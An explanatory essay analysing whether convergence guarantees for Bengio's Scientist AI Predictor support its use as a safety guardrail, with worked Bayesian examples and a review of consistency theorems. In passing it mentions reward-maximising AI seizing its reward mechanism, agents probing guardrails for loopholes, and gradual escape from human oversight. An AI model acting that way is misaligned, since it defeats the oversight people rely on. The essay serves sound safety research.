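# What asymptotic posterior-convergence guarantees say about finite trained networks

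## Posteriors, networks that approximate them, and the meaning of convergence

An asymptotic guarantee is a statement about what holds as a resource such as data, compute or model size grows without bound. Statisticians have long used such guarantees to justify methods that are inexact in practice. Some AI researchers now propose to train a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. They argue that the approximation becomes exact in the limit, so more compute makes the system safer. Critics reply that every real network stops short of the limit, and that the remaining error may be systematic, concentrate on rare or high-stakes questions, and be exploitable.

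The dispute has formed around a proposal named Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sketched an early version in the blog post *AI Scientists*, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned it into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its designers want it to be non-agentic, meaning that it should explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Its core is a trained network, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the Predictor, or Q. For a statement y and a context x, the Predictor outputs a probability Q(y | x), which should match the posterior probability P_n(y | x), where n is the number of observations in the dataset. The Predictor can also serve as a guardrail, a rule that withholds an output or action when its predicted risk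 of harm reaches a threshold, and could check the actions of other, agentic systems this way. Bengio does not claim that the match will be exact. "Neural nets are never going to be perfect," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, and he wants the system to estimate how reliable each answer is and to reject questions it cannot answer reliably.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a workshop knows that one in ten of its valves is defective. A defective valve fails a pressure test with probability 0.6, and a sound one fails with probability 0.1. A technician tests one valve twice, and it fails both times.

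The prior is the probability of each theory before the tests. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results if the theory is true, here 0.1 × 0.1 or 0.6 × 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the two for each theory and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valve is sound | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.2 |
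| Valve is defective | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.8 |

To predict a third test, a Bayesian averages the theories' predictions using the posterior as weights: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. The Predictor should give this kind of answer.

Scientist AI would average in the same way over a vast range of theories about the world. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior in which a theory's weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so simple theories start with an advantage that longer ones can overcome only by fitting the data better. They want the averaging for safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, ordinary training may settle on the other and produce a network that is confident the action is safe. The posterior keeps both theories, so averaging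 over it gives a substantial probability of harm.

The posterior of 0.8 is the right degree of belief for someone with this prior and these two test results, not a property of the tested valve, which is either sound or defective.

### Training a network to output posterior probabilities

The sum takes a few seconds with two theories but is infeasible with a realistic set of them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet, a sprinkler and all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion combinations. Older techniques such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the theories by random sampling, can approximate the sum, but they have to start afresh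 for each new problem. With amortised inference, developers do most of the computation in advance by training one network to output posterior answers directly. Each later query then takes a single quick pass through the network.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) showed how to train a network to match probabilities that nobody can compute. The method requires only the ability to draw samples from the prior. A program picks a theory at random from the prior, simulates a dataset from that theory, and hides one outcome. The network receives the rest of the dataset and assigns probabilities to the hidden outcome. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a numerical penalty for poor predictions, and repeats the cycle many times.

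In the valve example, the program would simulate a valve, run three tests on it and hide the third result. Out of a million simulated valves, about 45,000 fail the first two tests, and about half of those fail the third. To get a low average penalty on those cases, a network has to output 0.5, which is the posterior predictive probability, even though the program never uses Bayes' rule.

This works only with a suitable penalty. Let p be the posterior probability that a statement is true and q the network's answer. The log loss is −log q if the statement turns out true and −log(1 − q) if it turns out false, which gives an average of

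L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero at q = p and nowhere else, and that point is its minimum. The amount by which L(q) exceeds the minimum is the excess loss,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the third valve test, where p = 0.5, the average loss with natural logarithms is 0.693 at the correct answer. It rises to 0.714 if the network treats the valve as certainly defective and answers 0.6, and to 1.204 if it treats the valve as certainly sound and answers 0.1.

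A loss is strictly proper when, as here, the correct probability is the only answer that minimises the average loss. Squared error is also strictly proper, since its average exceeds the minimum by (q − p)². Absolute error is not, because at p = 0.3 its average is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. Training on it would push the network to treat a statement with a 30 per cent chance of being true as certainly false.

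Müller and colleagues prove that the log loss, averaged over all of training, equals the average divergence between the posterior and the network's answers, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. The posterior therefore uniquely minimizes the loss, provided the network can represent it, but only for queries that occur in training. The loss is an average over those queries, so the network's answers to other queries do not affect it. The constant is usually unknown, so developers cannot tell from the value of the training loss how much of it comes from divergence from the posterior.

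The 2025 Scientist AI plan of Bengio and colleagues follows the same principle as this recipe, which is to choose an objective that only the posterior minimizes and then use compute to get closer to it. The plan differs in relying on methods such as GFlowNets, which train a network to generate theories with probability proportional to prior times likelihood.

### Three different limits

"In the limit" can refer to more data, more capacity or more compute, and discussions of Bayesian networks often run them together.

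Suppose that the valve really is defective, so its true chance of failing the next test is 0.60. The exact posterior after two tests gives 0.50. Suppose also that a small network with the best possible weights would give 0.48, and that it actually gives 0.45 when training stops. The total error is 0.15, of which 0.10 comes from scarce data, 0.02 from limited capacity and 0.03 from incomplete training. More tests on the valve would move the 0.50 towards 0.60. A larger network would move the 0.48 towards 0.50, and longer training would move the 0.45 towards 0.48. Unlimited compute and capacity together would bring the network to 0.50, but no closer to 0.60.

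The data limit concerns only the posterior, not any network. If the technician runs twenty tests and the valve fails twelve, the odds that it is defective rise to roughly 370,000 to 1. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the truth as data grow. Consistency generally depends on realizability, the assumption that the prior gives positive probability to a correct theory. If the valve actually fails 30 per cent of its tests, neither theory is correct. After a long run of tests, the posterior will still put nearly all its probability on the valve being sound, because a failure rate of 0.1 fits such results slightly better than one of 0.6.

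Capacity determines how close the best network of a given design can come to the posterior. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied this for Gaussian process regression, a curve-fitting method whose exact posterior has a known formula. They constructed weights for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so that each layer carries out one step of an iterative calculation of the posterior's mean and variance. The error in those two numbers shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Their network also divides the range of possible outcomes into bins, which adds an error that finer bins can remove but extra layers cannot. The construction shows that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

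In the compute limit, the network's design and the dataset stay fixed while training goes on for longer, usually with more simulated examples. In tests on Gaussian processes, Müller and colleagues found that the network came closer to the exact posterior as they trained it on more simulated datasets. A network of fixed size can at best reach the closest approximation its design allows, and only if training does not get stuck first.

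The proponents generally mean growth in both capacity and compute. Bengio's blog post describes making networks "larger" and training them "for longer", and the 2025 plan counts both network size and the number of synthetic examples as computational resources. Bengio and colleagues argue that, because the examples are simulated, only computation limits the quality of the approximation. They call the remaining uncertainty about an answer "computational uncertainty" to distinguish it from uncertainty due to scarce data. The 2026 paper likewise keeps the dataset fixed and measures safety against P_n. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether P_n itself captures the relevant dangers.

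### Three kinds of convergence

Even with the data fixed, "the Predictor converges to the posterior" is ambiguous, because the Predictor answers many queries and its errors on them can shrink at different rates. Let e_t(k) be the absolute difference between the Predictor's and the posterior's answers to query k (k = 1, 2, 3, ...) after t training steps.

Pointwise convergence means that e_t(k) goes to zero for every query k. For any query and tolerance, there is a step after which the error on that query stays within the tolerance. That step can differ between queries, and there may be no single step after which the errors on all queries stay within the tolerance.

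Convergence in probability requires a query distribution, which gives the probability of each query. It means that for any tolerance, the probability of drawing a query whose error exceeds the tolerance goes to zero. Some queries may still have large errors, as long as their total probability goes to zero.

Uniform convergence means that the largest error over all queries goes to zero. For any tolerance, there is then a single step after which the error on every query stays below it. Uniform convergence implies the other two kinds, but neither of them implies uniform convergence when the list of queries is infinite.

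A Predictor can converge under the first two definitions and still make a large error at every training step. Suppose that at step t it is exact on every query except query t, where it is off by 0.5. Each query gets a wrong answer at only one step, so the Predictor converges pointwise. It also converges in probability. If query k occurs with probability 1/2^k, the chance of drawing the faulty query is about one in a thousand at step 10 and less than one in a million at step 20. The Predictor converges in probability under any other distribution too, because probabilities that add up to 1 over an infinite list must approach zero. Yet the largest error is 0.5 at every step. The example only shows what the two definitions allow, and a real training run is unlikely to behave so neatly.

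Now suppose the Predictor acts as a guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated probability of serious harm of 0.01 or more. Developers stop training at step t, and query t concerns an action for which the posterior probability of harm is 0.5. The Predictor outputs 0, so the guardrail lets the action through. This is a false negative, meaning that the guardrail passes an action it would have blocked if it had used the posterior probability. Training for longer moves the error to a rarer query but does not make it smaller.

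A real system has no infinite list of queries. Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy claims in terms of pointwise convergence and convergence in probability, and they restrict the Predictor to queries of bounded length. With a finite vocabulary, there are only finitely many such queries. Pointwise convergence on a finite list implies uniform convergence, because one can wait for the slowest query to converge, but that wait can be impractically long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if an error moved through even a minute fraction of them at one string per step, it would outlast any training run.

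## What the proponents claim and what their limit result assumes

### How the claim developed

The idea that extra compute would make such a system safer goes back at least to February 2024, when Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed a system that tracks every plausible theory and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. Bengio wanted the system's safety guarantees to converge to an exact upper bound on risk as compute grows and learning methods become more efficient.

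Bengio also considered what could go wrong before then. A network might give a wrong theory substantial probability, which would mostly make it too cautious. It might find the right theories but assign them slightly wrong probabilities, which developers could measure and allow for. The "really serious danger", Bengio wrote, is that it misses a plausible theory altogether. Suppose two theories fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the less probable one predicts that an action will cause harm. The posterior probability of harm is then 0.3. A network that gives the less probable theory a probability of one in a million will put the probability of harm close to zero. Developers who check the network by sampling theories from it will see the neglected theory about once in a million draws, so they will probably not notice the mistake. Bengio proposed also sampling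 from a more exploratory generator, and supplying the system with the theories in human writing so that, at worst, it would miss only theories that humans had missed too.

Later that year, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wrote that convergence to the posterior requires "only" asymptotic compute, not unlimited data. He contrasted this with most catastrophic AI scenarios, which get worse as AI becomes more powerful. The post introduced a paper on bounding the probability of harm. He and his co-authors had tested the bounds on toy problems where they could compute the posterior exactly. He listed the effect of approximation error as an open question and asked how developers could be sure that an agent had not learned to find loopholes in the network that estimates risk.

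The 2025 research plan used the strongest wording. Bengio and colleagues wrote that Scientist AI becomes "safer and more accurate with additional computing power" and that more compute "reliably improves accuracy". They also wrote that larger networks would "always" improve performance, because the objective's only optimum is the posterior and simulated examples never run out.

The proponents contrast this with systems that learn by maximizing reward. Given enough compute, such a system may discover that its best strategy is to seize control of the reward mechanism, so getting closer to the optimum makes it more dangerous. The contrast has some merit, because if the Predictor's optimum is the posterior, then training at least has a target that its designers can describe and that has no goals of its own.

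But an optimum is only the point where training should end, so it gives no reason to expect each increase in compute to bring an improvement. A comparison in the same plan gives a reason to doubt that it will. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Without visiting every spot on the map, the climber can never be sure of having found all the peaks.

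By 2026 the proponents had become more careful. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues write that the error rate "need not decrease monotonically at finite data or finite computation", and they leave finite-compute corrections to their accuracy claims outside the paper's scope.

As of December 2026 there seems to be no public report of a trained Scientist AI Predictor, so the case for its accuracy rests on the argument in the 2026 paper, which contains no experiments. Bengio and colleagues list the properties that the data processing and the training objective must have, but give no finished algorithm for either. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described a system under construction. LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, is developing it. According to TVN24's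 Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada has committed C$150 million to the project and Germany €100 million.

### A unique optimum and an assumed convergence

The argument starts from a condition on the training objective J, which gives every possible Predictor a score. Under Requirement 3.34 of the paper,

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q that differs from P_n.

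The posterior is thus the only Predictor with a perfect score. The minimum of J is known, which is usually not true of the log loss. Bengio and colleagues also require that any sequence of Predictors whose scores shrink to zero converge to the posterior on each query.

Bengio and colleagues discussed an exception to uniqueness in 2025. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero. A Predictor asked whether a valve is defective, given that it both passed and failed the same test, could therefore give any answer without penalty. Bengio and colleagues regard this freedom as a safety problem because a hidden process could use it to influence events, and they want developers to exclude inconsistent questions.

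Requirement 3.34 describes the target but leaves open whether training reaches it. J scores every possible assignment of probabilities to queries, but developers can only adjust the weights of a particular network. That network may be too small, and its training may stall before reaching the target or miss a theory that rarely appears in the sampled examples.

Assumption 4.13 fills this gap. Let λ_n be the distribution of queries in deployment and Q_t the Predictor after t training steps. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are tolerances δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

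λ_n(|Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

This is convergence in probability, which is most of what an accuracy argument would need to establish. If someone proved that training drives J to zero, the assumption would follow from Requirement 3.34 under any fixed distribution of queries. The paper contains no such proof, and it is hard to see how it could without specifying a network, an objective and a training algorithm.

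Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't limit how slowly the tolerance shrinks. If the tolerance after t steps is 1/log₁₀ t, for example, it is 0.25 after ten thousand steps, 0.125 after a hundred million, and 0.001 only after 10^1000. A Predictor that converged this slowly would satisfy the assumption but would never be useful.

The distribution λ_n also stays fixed when the Predictor changes. This assumption fits a stream of ordinary questions better than it fits an agent that adapts its proposals to what the guardrail allows.

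### Confident mistakes become rare

From this assumption Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call epistemic caution. It concerns cases where the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not. For a chosen level ρ, a query counts as a failure if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ,

or if the mirror image holds near 1. With ρ = 0.02, the Predictor fails when it puts the probability of harm below 0.01 and the posterior puts it above 0.02. Training produces epistemic caution if the probability of drawing a failure goes to zero as compute grows.

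Proposition 4.14 states that if the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's, its confident mistakes must become rare. Every such failure at ρ = 0.02 involves a gap of more than 0.01 between the two answers. The tolerance δ_t eventually drops below 0.01, and from then on every failure is also a miss of the kind that Assumption 4.13 makes increasingly rare. The proof is short and sound, but nearly all of its content comes from that assumption.

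The definition also leaves out some false negatives. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated probability of harm of 0.01 or more, the posterior gives 0.015 and the Predictor gives 0.009. The guardrail allows an action that it would have blocked using the posterior. This doesn't count as a failure at any level of ρ, because near zero a failure requires the Predictor's estimate to be less than half the posterior's. Such misses matter less than near-zero estimates of a large risk, but a guardrail may make many of them.

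In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues caution that the guarantee concerns a distribution, so after any finite amount of training there may still be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare these failures to those of well-established scientific theories when experiments probe a new regime. The comparison should worry anyone who relies on the guardrail, because the errors of such theories are concentrated in conditions nobody had tested, and a new and dangerous action is likely to fall in untested conditions too.

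Whether failures are rare in practice also depends on how many queries the system handles. If one query in a million is a failure and the system handles ten million queries a day, it will make about ten confident mistakes a day. The proposition implies that, for any threshold above zero, the Predictor's failure rate stays below that threshold after some training step. It does not identify the step, and developers cannot recognise it without some way of comparing the Predictor with the posterior.

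### Deducible statements and safety margins

Proposition 4.16 covers statements whose truth or falsity follows from the data. Here Bengio and colleagues use the Predictor as a classifier that labels a statement "true" when its probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. They argue that, with enough data and computation, the classifier's error rate approaches the one the posterior would have with unlimited data.

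Thresholds cause little trouble for deducible statements, because the posterior is 0 or 1. If the classifier answers "true" above 0.95, it will still answer correctly on a true statement when the error in the estimated posterior is below 0.05. But getting the error that low may take an enormous amount of compute. Arithmetic determines whether a given 600-digit number has a factor below some bound, but a network may have no better answer than 0.5 until someone does the calculation. The proponents accept this, and do not assume that the Predictor can recognise which statements are deducible.

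The proof combines the compute limit with the data limit. The target changes each time the dataset grows, and the proof does not establish how much more compute the new target requires. The compute half cites Requirement 3.34 and concludes that the Predictor approaches the posterior "with enough computation". It therefore depends on the same unproved step as before, from the existence of a unique optimum to the Predictor reaching it.

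The proof establishes pointwise convergence, which is uniform on a finite list of queries. Allowing queries of up to 1,000 tokens, a modest length for describing a real situation, raises the earlier count of about 10^470 strings to about 10^4699. Tests can cover only a negligible fraction of them. To extend a measured error from the tested queries to the rest, developers would need to know how errors vary between queries, which they can't infer from the list being finite.

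Most interesting statements are not deducible, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can deduce from today's data whether a particular drug will harm a particular patient. They respond by turning to statements about the posterior itself. "The posterior probability of harm is below 0.01" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, even if the harm itself is uncertain. Claim 4.18 shows how to judge such statements with a safety margin. If the Predictor is within δ of the posterior, then

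Q(y | x) between ℓ + δ and h − δ implies P_n(y | x) between ℓ and h.

A guardrail meant to stop actions with a posterior risk of 0.01 or more could therefore release only those with a predicted risk below 0.01 − δ. With δ = 0.004, the cut-off is 0.006. With δ = 0.02, it is negative, and the guardrail blocks everything. If society would tolerate a catastrophe only at odds of one in a million, δ must be smaller than a millionth. At that threshold, a Predictor that always came within one percentage point of the posterior would still make the guardrail block every action, though it would be remarkably accurate by most standards.

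The logic of the margin is simple and correct, but nobody has measured δ. Measuring it directly would require the posterior itself. Bengio suggested in 2024 that training errors could provide an estimate, and the 2025 plan adds standard techniques for quantifying a network's uncertainty. These methods may work when probabilities are slightly wrong, but they are less promising when the network misses a theory, because samples drawn from that network contain few signs of the omission. Asking the Predictor whether the posterior risk is below 0.01 is not an independent check, since the answer comes from the same weights. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying this computational uncertainty to future work.

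The claim also holds only with probability greater than 1 − β, where β is the chance that a query's error exceeds δ. That chance is an average over all queries in deployment, so it does not limit how often the error exceeds δ on the small subset of queries that concern serious harm.

### The guardrail in the limit

The last part of the argument moves from accurate answers to safe deployment. The paper's guardrail compares two futures, one in which the system releases an answer and one in which it withholds it. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are

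logit p = log(p/(1 − p)).

If withholding leaves the probability of harm at 0.001 and releasing raises it to 0.002, the increase is about 0.69. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives the same figure. The guardrail withholds the answer if the Predictor's estimate of the increase is at least a threshold α.

To judge a whole deployment, Bengio and colleagues define the deployment risk a_H. Let H be the harmful event that designers want to avoid. Then

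a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | deploy Q behind the guardrail) − logit P_n(H | withhold every answer),

with negative values set to zero. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, even though the Predictor makes the guardrail's decisions. If the posterior puts harm at 0.001 for a system that never answers and at 0.003 for the guarded one, the deployment risk is about 1.1. A Predictor is dangerous if its deployment risk exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose.

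Appendix A then gives the limit result. As training continues, Q_t approaches P_n, so the guardrail's behaviour approaches that of a guardrail run by the exact posterior. If the posterior's guardrail is safe enough, the system's deployment risk converges to an acceptable value:

a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe.

The claim that converging answers lead to converging decisions does not hold as stated. Let the threshold α be 0.5, and suppose the posterior's estimate of the increase for one answer is exactly 0.5, so its guardrail withholds the answer. Suppose the Predictor's estimate after t steps is 0.5 − 1/t. This estimate converges to 0.5 but is below the threshold at every step, so the Predictor's guardrail always releases the answer. If the harm is possible only when the answer is released, the deployment risk never converges to the posterior's.

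This is easy to repair mathematically. A finite set of queries produces only finitely many increases, so almost every choice of α avoids all of them. The threshold then lies some positive distance from the nearest increase, and once every estimate is accurate to within that distance, the two guardrails agree on every query. The numbers the system releases need similar care, since a dam operator who opens the gates at a forecast of 0.5 may leave them shut at 0.499. The paper rounds answers to a fixed number of bits, which solves this problem in all but exceptional cases. The limit result therefore holds with a mild extra condition. But among 10^4699 queries the smallest distance may be tiny, so full agreement may come extremely late.

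Using log-odds also requires a more accurate Predictor, because a small error in probability can be a large error in log-odds. If releasing an answer raises the posterior risk from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-odds increase by 2.3. A Predictor that outputs 0.001 in both cases is off by at most 0.009 in probability, but it detects no increase.

The other premise is that the posterior's own guardrail is safe enough, or a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe. Bengio and colleagues stress that this does not follow from the rule for individual answers, because many small increases can add up. Suppose α is 0.1, harm starts at a probability of 0.001, and each of 100 answers adds 0.09 to its log-odds. Every answer passes the check, but together they add 9, which raises the probability of harm to about 0.89. A perfect Predictor would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers,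 but leave the details to future work. In this example, a total budget of 1 would mean a threshold of 0.01 per answer. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false where people depend on the answer in an emergency.

Even if both premises hold, the limit result does not imply that a more accurate Predictor is safer. The table gives an invented example with a threshold of α = 1.

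| Source of the estimates | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.65 | Withhold |
| Smaller network | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.90 | Withhold |
| Larger network | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.84 | Release |

The larger network is as close to the posterior as the smaller one when the answer is withheld, and much closer when the answer is released. Yet it makes the wrong decision where the smaller network made the right one, because the smaller network's error, though larger, happened to be on the cautious side. More training would eventually correct the mistake, but a developer who upgraded at this point would get a more accurate network that makes a less safe decision on this query.

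Bengio and colleagues recognise that training might produce dangerous Predictors before it converges to the posterior. Their main theorem uses further assumptions to bound the probability of a dangerous Predictor at every training step, and they present Appendix A as a fallback for readers who reject that theorem.

### The reply on limited compute

In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that there is little reason to trust an approximation when exact Bayesian inference is intractable and real data are finite, shifting and sometimes chosen by an adversary. They reply that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory and that theirs "scale with available resources". The comparison is only partly right, because learning theory also has many results that bound the error for a stated number of examples. A guarantee that scales with resources in any useful sense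 would need a rate of that kind, which the 2026 paper does not provide.

The proponents also point to the Explainer, a component that proposes intermediate statements relevant to a query. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages the answers it gets from several sets of statements. Averaging reduces independent random errors but not errors that all the answers share. Suppose each answer has an independent random error of about 0.1 and a shared error of 0.02. Averaging 100 answers shrinks the random part to about 0.01, and averaging 10,000 shrinks it to about 0.001, but the shared error stays at 0.02. If the Explainer never proposes the mechanism by which an action would cause harm, every answer will share that omission.

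The rest of the reply advises users to set conservative thresholds, add margins for approximation error, and prefer abstention when uncertainty is large. This is sensible, but the guardrail as defined does not abstain just because the Predictor is uncertain. If the Predictor answered 0.5 to every question, the estimated increase from releasing rather than withholding would be zero, and the guardrail would release everything for any α above zero. To abstain out of ignorance, the system needs a separate estimate of how far the Predictor may be from the posterior, which is the unmeasured δ. Bengio and colleagues list an error estimator for the guardrail as a direction for further engineering.

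Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns errors that form a coordinated pattern. They explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute, so neither the limit result nor the safety argument covers an isolated false negative in an undertrained Predictor. They chose to study harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as a gradual escape from human oversight. But a guardrail that decides whether a laboratory may synthesise a dangerous virus could fail with one wrong answer.

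## What consistency theorems promise about growing data

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would still have all of the posterior's errors. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied when and how quickly a posterior approaches the truth as data grow. Most of their theorems are about exact posteriors, so they apply to a network only to the extent that the network matches one.

### Doob's theorem

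The first general result came from the mathematician Joseph Doob, who published it in 1949 with only an outline of a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies a complete one. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories imply the same distribution, so that unlimited data could tell any two apart. Then there is a set of theories with total prior probability 1 on which the posterior is consistent. If any theory θ in that set is true, then with probability 1

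P_n(B) → 1 as n → ∞

for every neighbourhood B of θ, meaning every set that contains all the theories sufficiently close to θ.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals their current belief. In the valve example, the probability that the valve is defective is 0.8 after two failed tests. A third failure would raise it to 0.96, and a pass would lower it to 0.64. Each result has probability 0.5, so the expected value after the third test is still 0.8. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a martingale confined between 0 and 1 eventually converges. Here it converges to the truth, because endless tests would reveal the valve's failure rate, which determines whether the valve is defective.

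Under the theorem, the posterior can still fail on a set of theories with prior probability zero. If a prior assigns all its probability to one theory, that set includes every other theory. Miller thinks objecting to the theorem on these grounds misses the point, because a well-chosen prior can make the exceptions very rare. For example, when a theory consists of a few adjustable numbers and the prior is spread over all their values, the exceptions have zero volume. But we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular theory is an exception, and when theories have infinitely many adjustable numbers, the exceptions can be numerous even under a prior that looks sensible.

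The problem disappears if the theories form a countable list, as all theories that can be written as finite strings of symbols do. A set with prior probability 1 must then include every theory that has positive prior probability, so the posterior is consistent at each of them. The prior favoured for Scientist AI covers such a list and weights theories by their length in bits. The guarantee still requires one of the theories on the list to be exactly right.

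### Priors that lead to a wrong answer

When observations have finitely many possible values, the prior only has to give some probability to theories arbitrarily close to the truth for the posterior to converge to the truth. Freedman's 1963 paper *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* showed that this can fail when observations have infinitely many possible values.

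This example simplifies a construction from Kleijn's *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016). A die has infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and face k has probability 1/2^k. The prior gives probability 1/2 to a false theory Q, under which face k has probability 2/3^k. It divides the other half among theories R₁, R₂, R₃, ..., where R_k agrees with the truth except that it rules out face k. R_k approaches the truth as k grows, so the prior gives positive probability to theories arbitrarily close to the truth.

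But every face eventually comes up, and rolling face k rules out R_k. A thousand rolls will nearly always eliminate R₁ to R₇. The remaining theories fit the data far better than Q, by a factor of about 10^51 on average. Yet if the prior weights of the R_k fall steeply enough, the remaining theories' combined weight is too small for even that advantage to make up for it, and the posterior probability of Q approaches 1. Freedman blames such failures on a prior with a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails", since any finite dataset leaves infinitely many rare outcomes unobserved.

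This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because the true distribution has prior probability zero. But it means that a prior that only comes close to the truth may not be enough for consistency.

Bayesians objected that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, answered with priors of a kind that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one example, a statistician estimates a quantity from repeated noisy measurements without knowing the distribution of the noise. The prior for the noise is a symmetrised version of the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions. If the true value is 0, then for certain noise distributions with three peaks the estimate ends up near a wrong value γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The mean or median of the measurements would have given the right answer.

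In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published conditions that exclude these failures. Her theorem requires statistical tests that can separate the truth from all theories outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero as data grow. It also requires the prior to give positive probability to the theories within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood goes to 1. Freedman's prior fails the second condition, because a theory that rules out a possible outcome has infinite divergence from the truth, however rare the outcome.

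Schwartz's theorem applies to a specified truth, whereas Doob's applies to almost every truth under the prior. Kleijn shows that Schwartz's condition on the prior is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is also hard to check without knowing the truth, unless the prior meets it for every candidate truth. Nobody has a list of those candidates for a system that should reason about the whole world.

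### When every theory is wrong

Realizability is often implausible. When it fails, statisticians call the model misspecified. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under suitable conditions the posterior then concentrates near the theory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Sometimes this is good enough. For example, if a statistician fits a curve assuming normally distributed measurement errors, the posterior can still concentrate near the right curve when the errors follow a different distribution.

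The closest theory by this measure may still predict danger poorly, because the divergence weights each outcome by how often it occurs. Suppose one in 10,000 operations of a plant ends in an accident. Theory A puts the chance at one in ten million, and theory B gets it right. The error adds about 0.0006 per observation to A's average log loss. If A describes ordinary operations slightly better than B, by 0.001 per observation, the posterior will eventually favour A. After 100,000 operations, the evidence favours A by a factor of more than 10^17, even though the data contain about ten accidents.

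The posterior can also fail to find the closest theory. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with simulated data. For each data point, a program tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to pure noise with mean zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to 0. The best prediction of y is always 0, which is what the simplest curve in the model, a flat line, predicts. The model's only error is assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere.

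As the sample grew, the posterior shifted toward ever more complicated curves and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian inference worked well. The problem comes from averaging complicated curves, which can agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their average prediction is then narrow at 0 and spread out elsewhere, which matches the real noise better than any single curve can. The average therefore has an excellent log loss, but its predictions of y get worse as measured by squared error. So a Predictor with a low log loss may still perform poorly at the task people use it for.

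Grünwald and van Ommen suggest raising the likelihood to a power η below 1, so that the data shift the posterior more slowly. In one example, their method for choosing η from the data gave a value of about 0.4 and largely removed the problem. They note that their example shows what can happen in principle, and that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar failures. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, also use examples to show that a prior with enough weight near the closest theory does not by itself guarantee that the posterior concentrates there.

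### How quickly the posterior learns

A consistent posterior may still need more data to converge than anyone will ever have. When the truth has a single rival, each observation raises the log odds in favour of the truth by an average equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories. If a valve is defective and the rival theory is that it is sound, the divergence is about 0.75 per test. Going from prior odds of 1:9 to posterior odds of 1,000,000:1 requires the log odds to rise by about 16, which takes about 21 tests. If the theories differ only about an accident rate, as in the plant example, and the true rate is one in 10,000 but the rival puts it at one in ten million, the same rise takes about 27,000 observations. If they differ only about an action that nobody has ever tried, the divergence on the available data is zero, and the posterior odds stay equal to the prior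 odds.

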